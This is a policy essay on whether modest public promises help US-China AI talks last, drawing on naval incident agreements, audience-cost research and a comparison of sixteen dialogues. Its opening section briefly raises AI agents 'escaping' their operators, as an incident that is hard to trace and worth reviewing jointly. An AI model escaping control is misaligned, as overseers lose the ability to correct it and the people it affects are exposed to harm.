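Warner and Gorshkov could promise that their captains would follow the rules because the warships belonged to their governments and they could punish captains who disobeyed. Pedrozo thought a similar agreement with China would miss much of the problem because fishing boats and civilian agencies did most of the harassing. This problem is greater with AI because private companies run most of the advanced agents, and an agreement between two testing agencies wouldn't by itself bind those companies.

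An AI incident is also harder to observe than a naval one. When two ships nearly collide, both crews know it and can bring photographs to the next review. The victim of an escaped AI agent often can't trace it without the other side's help, so an AI agreement would depend on trust in a way the naval agreement didn't.

The naval rules revealed few secrets, and they stayed useful because ships still take time to turn. AI incident reports are more likely to reveal secrets, and a list of forbidden behaviour for AI agents could be out of date within a year. The list would need frequent revision at the reviews, whereas naval officers rarely had to revise their rules.

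Fear of nuclear war probably made American and Soviet leaders unusually willing to accept small restraints. Few AI accidents so far have carried a comparable risk, so a leader who is angry about chips may think it is safe to cancel a meeting. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face alarmed both governments but didn't kill anyone.

AI researchers read the same papers, use many of the same tools and often studied at the same universities, an advantage the Soviet and American navies lacked in 1972. Griffiths describes a State Department adviser who was astonished by how frankly naval officers discussed a serious incident with their Soviet counterparts. Engineers from two AI companies might be just as frank about why an agent escaped, if their lawyers and governments let them meet.

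## Does promising less keep talks going?

American officials said before the Geneva talks in 2024 that they weren't seeking any particular deliverables. This is a common form of *expectation management*, which is what the parties say before a meeting about how much it will achieve, and how they describe it afterwards. The argument for promising little is that a disappointing meeting won't look like a failure. Meeting again then does officials less political harm at home, so the talks are more likely to survive a shock such as a new chip ban or a collision at sea.

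The Geneva talks count against this argument, since the public promises were tiny and no second round followed. But one case isn't enough to reject it, and political scientists have studied parts of the argument in other settings.

### What negotiators can sell at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a *two-level game*. A negotiator bargains with a foreign counterpart and also with legislators, ministries, companies and others at home who can block the result. Putnam used the term *win-set* for all the agreements that a negotiator's side at home would accept. The two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

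Suppose American and Chinese officials are considering a list of contact points, an exchange of testing methods, inspections of data centres and looser chip controls. The Americans could defend the first two to Congress, and the Chinese could defend them in Beijing. The Chinese would also welcome looser chip controls, but the Americans could not defend those. Neither side could defend inspections. That leaves the contact list and the exchange of methods, which is roughly what the two governments were discussing in 2026.

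Public promises can shrink a leader's win-set, the range of agreements that would be accepted at home. If a president has told voters that he will get inspections, a contact list that would otherwise have been acceptable looks like a defeat.

Putnam also argued that win-sets depend on how bad it would be to have no agreement. If failure would do little harm, people at home can be choosy. This fits the return to talks in 2026 rather well. Washington became interested because Mythos had made having no channel look dangerous, and there is little sign that lower expectations played a part.

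### The price of breaking a promise

In the 1990s, James Fearon gave political scientists the idea of *audience costs*, the political harm a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. The leader might lose approval or, in the worst case, be removed from office. This risk gives a foreign government more reason to believe the threat.

A leader who promises a joint test by June will look foolish if it hasn't happened by July, so he has a reason to make his officials finish it. If he promises only to "exchange views", he avoids that embarrassment but also loses the pressure to deliver. Promising less might therefore keep talks going while making them less productive.

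Audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who expect them avoid making the threat. Tomz (2007) got around this with survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He asked more than 1,100 American adults to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he had threatened to send troops and then hadn't. About 49 percent disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with 33 percent for the one who had said the country would stay out. The United States stayed out of the war in both stories, so the 16-point gap is the added disapproval from making a threat and not carrying it out.

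*Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to testing a promise to hold talks, because it covered promises as well as threats. Its 2,226 participants read a similar story, but in some versions the president promised to stay out and then sent troops. He lost support for breaking that promise too, though less than for an empty threat. When he said that new information had changed his mind, people punished him less, and those who read about an abandoned threat rewarded him.

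It is less clear why people disapprove. They may dislike leaders who say one thing and do another, although a common explanation is that they worry about their own country's reputation. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes an experiment in which some Americans read about a foreign leader instead of their own president. They still disapproved when the foreign leader backed down from a threat, even though this did not affect America's reputation.

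If so, the dislike could extend to broken promises about talks, but the political damage would probably be much smaller. All these experiments concerned war. Few voters are likely to know that the Super Intelligence Dialogue has a deadline, and a president who misses it can blame Beijing or cite new information. Xi doesn't face voters. He may worry about party colleagues or nationalist opinion, but a survey of Americans can't measure how much.

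The experiments also leave out the political damage at home from being seen to talk to a rival at all, which may be the larger harm. In May 2026, Mehta of CSIS found almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Promising less wouldn't necessarily satisfy critics like these, who could reasonably ask why officials were flying to Geneva for talks they didn't expect to produce anything.

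### Why a dialogue may need something to show

The opposite claim is that a dialogue has to produce something visible early or lose its sponsors. Sponsors have to pay for the flights, release technical staff from other work and defend the meetings when relations are bad. After two or three rounds with no result, a minister will probably move the staff to other work.

There is some evidence that promising less keeps talks going. Washington withdrew its funding from the track 1.5 nuclear dialogue after the dialogue did not lead to official talks. But this took 15 years, so sponsors can wait a long time.

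The Geneva meeting suggests that sponsors judge talks by what they privately hoped for. Reporters had been told to expect little, but the large American delegation arrived with "high hopes that were abruptly dashed", four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times. The modest briefing may have spared the White House a bad headline, but it didn't prevent disappointment among the officials whose enthusiasm the next round would depend on.

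Sun and Zhang may therefore have identified the more important problem when they complained that the two sides had expected different things. The preliminary meetings they proposed would let the delegations adjust their expectations, and unofficial experts could go over the results afterwards. A government could manage expectations between the negotiators in this way without telling the public anything.

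Early results don't guarantee that talks will last either. The AI talks ended despite Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons, and the US-Russia talks on ransomware ended despite the arrests of January 2022. The people who might have built on these results had left office in the first case and gone into a much larger conflict in the second.

The timing of an announcement also matters. In September 2026, American officials announced their plan for an incident line before Trump and Xi met. Kelly and colleagues then described the summit as ending "without a formal AI agreement". If nobody had mentioned the plan beforehand, the later promise of a channel might have looked like a pleasant surprise.

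Officials who promise little before talks can also raise expectations by boasting afterwards. Ten days after warning his audience to have no illusions, Bessent called the unpublished understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. If Chinese officials ever deny having agreed to it, the disappointment will be public.

### Talking for the side effects

Governments may keep meeting even when nobody expects a result. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), the American strategist Fred Iklé discusses *side effects*, the benefits of negotiating that don't depend on reaching an agreement.

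A delegation can use talks to learn which subjects make the other side nervous and who in the room has the authority to answer. Talks are also useful for propaganda. The Chinese delegation in Geneva got to tell the public that it had confronted Washington over chips, and the American delegation got to say that it had raised China's misuse of AI. A government may also hope that its rival will hold off on new restrictions while the talks continue, and some Americans suspect Beijing of wanting this.

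Iklé's account fits the maritime talks, where both navies could complain and be satisfied without solving anything. It also helps explain why Beijing could accept the AI dialogue in 2026 without the chip concessions it wanted.

This explanation is hard to disprove because almost any meeting has some side effect. It is more useful if we look at who attends. A government that wants to understand how the other side tests its models should send engineers. If it sends only spokesmen and trade negotiators, it is probably after something else.

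### What people advised in 2026

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, VOA reported. China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither government wants to limit its own options. If McGuire is right, a government that promises little is accurately predicting what it can deliver. That wouldn't make the talks any stronger, but a government that promised more would probably fail to keep its promises.

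Others gave similar advice with more optimism. Sam Bresnick called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit", and Melanie Sisson thought even a modest agreement could be something to build on. Jake Sullivan, whose Geneva channel hadn't lasted, still argued in Arab News that nothing could replace a direct dialogue between governments, "even if it is quite modest at first". ChinaTalk suggested a working group that starts with information sharing that requires little of either side and "ratchets up" to real technical and political cooperation.

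The claim that small agreements lead to larger ones needs evidence. Modest talks can stay modest for decades, as the maritime meetings nearly did. A working group would be more likely to move on if its members agreed at the start on what would come next and when. For example, they could agree to test a downloadable model together once they had exchanged three incident reports. But they would then be promising more from the start.

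The consultant George Chen was talking about farm trade when he advised starting with something easy, so his remark doesn't specifically support starting with easy AI subjects. He also told Ng that a farm deal could help Trump politically after Republican losses in the midterm elections, particularly in agricultural states. Soybean farmers will notice if China buys more soybeans, but an AI contact list has no comparable group of voters supporting it, so governments can easily agree on one and then forget it.

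Xiao wants the AI dialogue to manage shared risks and reduce misunderstandings, and considers it unrealistic to expect the rivalry to end. She also criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda, because this lets Washington decide what everyone thinks the talks are for. Even a government with modest aims needs to state them, because otherwise its negotiators may not know when they have achieved them.

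She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". This would be hard to follow. If officials met four times a year and Washington avoided new restrictions for a month before each meeting, it could not impose any for a third of the year. Beijing would also have a reason to ask for more meetings, and American officials who suspected this would agree to fewer. A promise not to *announce* restrictions in the week before a meeting would be easier to keep.

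Washington ignored the request in November, tightening its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, but the presidents still met. An AI session planned for the following week may have been a harder test. Taiwan's United Daily News reported on 21 November, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the two governments had confirmed the session for the 27th. No report seems to confirm that it took place, and without one it is impossible to say whether restraint would have made a difference.

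Some proposals would limit talks to one subject but could still require companies to change a great deal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed a narrow conversation about the most extreme risks, starting with how to test for them, much as carmakers crash-test cars. Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, thought the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

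*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, mainly warns that talks will achieve too much. It supports crisis channels but opposes any enforceable limits on American AI companies, and notes that the treaties on naval power and biological weapons also began with talks. This suggests a better reason for modest promises than fear of embarrassment, since an administration that rules out limits in advance might persuade such sceptics to tolerate the meetings. But it would also give up limits it might later want.

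### The argument that it is all theatre

Some critics think the modest results are worthless or even harmful. Passey (2024), for example, argues in *Why Military-To-Military Communication With China Won’t Stop A War* that more phone lines wouldn't have helped in the Hainan crisis of 2001, because Chinese officials left the existing line unanswered.

Passey blames this on officials' fear of speaking without the Communist Party's approval, which he thinks has worsened under Xi. American officials drew the wrong lesson from 2001 and asked for better lines, while Beijing got an American apology and had no reason to behave differently next time. He concludes that efforts to improve communication are "little more than political theater", and that Chinese leaders know their system makes the channels meaningless. He accepts, however, that an open line is better than a closed one.

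Governments can evidently announce much the same modest result several times. The United States and China agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023. Their defence ministers agreed to establish military channels in October 2025, and in September 2026 Beijing said the two sides would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

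The argument is, if anything, more worrying for AI. A president who has announced an incident channel can tell anxious voters that he is dealing with the danger, while companies go on testing their agents as before. Because he promised so little, nobody can show that he broke his word. The talks might last for decades because they don't inconvenience anyone. Counting meetings would not refute Passey, since he could accept that talks held for show will last a long time.

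But Passey goes too far in calling the channels meaningless. General Milley got through in 2020, when relations were very bad, with a message Beijing wanted to hear. Passey's argument is also stronger against hotlines than against scheduled meetings. An official who can't improvise on a hotline call can still bring approved answers to a meeting, and can agree there on what a duty officer may say without asking permission.

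Whether talks held for show do harm depends on what they replace. If McGuire is right about the limits of the relationship, the two governments wouldn't have agreed to anything stronger without the talks. But each government can make its own companies safer without its rival's permission. If politicians use the talks as an excuse to delay domestic safety rules, the talks could leave people worse off, even if they are friendly and last a long time.

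### How the cases compare

The table covers the main dialogues and channels discussed so far. "Communication only" means that the parties promised to talk or send messages but didn't have to limit their own behaviour or do technical work together. Several classifications are debatable.

| Case | Communication only? | What the parties promised | First result | Shock | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
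| Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | Yes | A line for urgent messages | A working line that summer | Middle East war, 1967 | The leaders used it, and it still existed in 2024 |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Yes | A day's warning of missile launches | Regular notices | Russia suspended New START, 2023 | Notices apparently continued |
| US-China maritime talks, 1998 | Yes | Yearly meetings | Meetings, but no written rules until 2014 | Hainan, 2001; Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Resumed after five months, then after 20 |
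| Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue, 2004 | Yes | Private discussion | Frank exchanges | Washington withdrew funding, 2019 | One unofficial meeting in 2024 |
| US-China defence phone link, 2008 | Yes | Calls by appointment | A call about earthquake relief | Balloon, 2023 | China refused a call, and ministers spoke 14 months later |
| US-Russia cyber measures, 2013 | Mostly | Regular talks and an urgent link | A working link | Crimea, 2014 | Talks stopped, but the link carried a warning in 2016 |
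| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, 2019 | Yes | Private discussion | Glossaries after almost five years | Pandemic and two changes of president | 14 rounds by June 2026 |
| US-Russia ransomware talks, 2021 | Yes | Expert talks | Arrests in Russia | Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Ended |
| US-China arms control talks, 2023 | Yes | Official talks | One round | Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | China halted them |
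| Geneva AI talks, 2024 | Yes | An exchange of views | No joint statement | Change of president, 2025 | No second round |
| US-China AI dialogue, 2026 | Yes | An exchange of views and an incident channel | Separate statements | Chip rule, November 2026 | The presidents met, but no separate session is confirmed |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | No | Limits on ships and aircraft | A further protocol in 1973 | Afghanistan, 1979 | Reviews continued |
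| Laboratory exchanges, 1994 | No | Joint technical work | A demonstration in 1998 | Spying scandal, 1999 | Only civilian work returned |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | No | A shared early-warning office | None | Disputes over missile defence and money | Never opened |
| Cooperative Airspace Initiative, working from 2011 | No | Shared radar data | Exercises | Crimea, 2014 | Abandoned |
| US-China cyber agreement, 2015 | No | No hacking for trade secrets | Three meetings by the end of 2016 | Change of president, 2017 | One round of a replacement |

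Of the 11 arrangements that promised only or mostly communication, five clearly continued or resumed. Of the five that promised more, only Incidents at Sea did. The difference slightly favours modest promises. The first group's five include the defence phone link, although UA.News notes that there was little contact through it after the two governments agreed to restore it. Counting it as a failure would reduce that group's total to four out of 11. The cases are also the ones that left good records, so the proportions are weak evidence about rival dialogues in general.

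Whether talks last may depend more on how definite the promise is than on how small it is. The official channels that lasted gave their staff specific tasks, such as sending a notice before a launch or discussing the past year's encounters at sea. The arms control talks of 2023 and the Geneva talks offered little beyond a conversation, and both stopped after one round.

The US-Russia cyber measures allow a closer comparison, because the Crimea crisis stopped the general discussions but not the link for urgent questions. Still, a link can survive partly because officials can use it without appearing in public with their rivals.

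### Leaders and the wider relationship

Modest expectations didn't secure a second round after Geneva. The White House hadn't promised a treaty, so it had no broken promise to explain. Lawfare described Geneva as the first of the meetings Biden and Xi had agreed to, and American officials wanted to continue, but the next president wasn't interested. Low expectations gave his officials no reason to reconsider and made the dialogue easy to forget once it was abandoned.

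Leaders' interest explains several other cases at least as well as the size of the promise does. China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 although the two sides had promised very little in them, and the talks resumed only after Biden and Xi decided to restore military contacts. In 2024 Beijing stopped the arms control talks because of disagreements over Taiwan but kept the maritime talks, which were equally modest, so the size of the promise can't explain why it treated the two differently.

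The two presidents' personal relationship in 2026 makes it even harder to tell what effect modest promises had. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, the two countries would never have a problem. The AI dialogue might have continued after the chip rule because its aims were modest, or because neither man wanted to spoil the visit. The US-China Board of Trade had a much more measurable task, which was to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Its agriculture group still held its first talks a week after the chip rule.

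Governments that get on badly tend to promise less, and their talks are more likely to collapse whatever they promise. That would make modest promises look less useful than they are. Governments may also choose modest subjects because they very much want to keep talking, which would have the opposite effect. Sixteen cases are far too few to separate these explanations.

The AI dialogue also depends on trade. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that the September discussion was the countries' first on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, and that follow-up work would go through the same mechanism. United Daily News reported that officials were also using it to prepare the November session. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the AI officials still meet that spring, this would be much better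 evidence that the talks can last than anything that happened in Shenzhen, especially if neither president attends.
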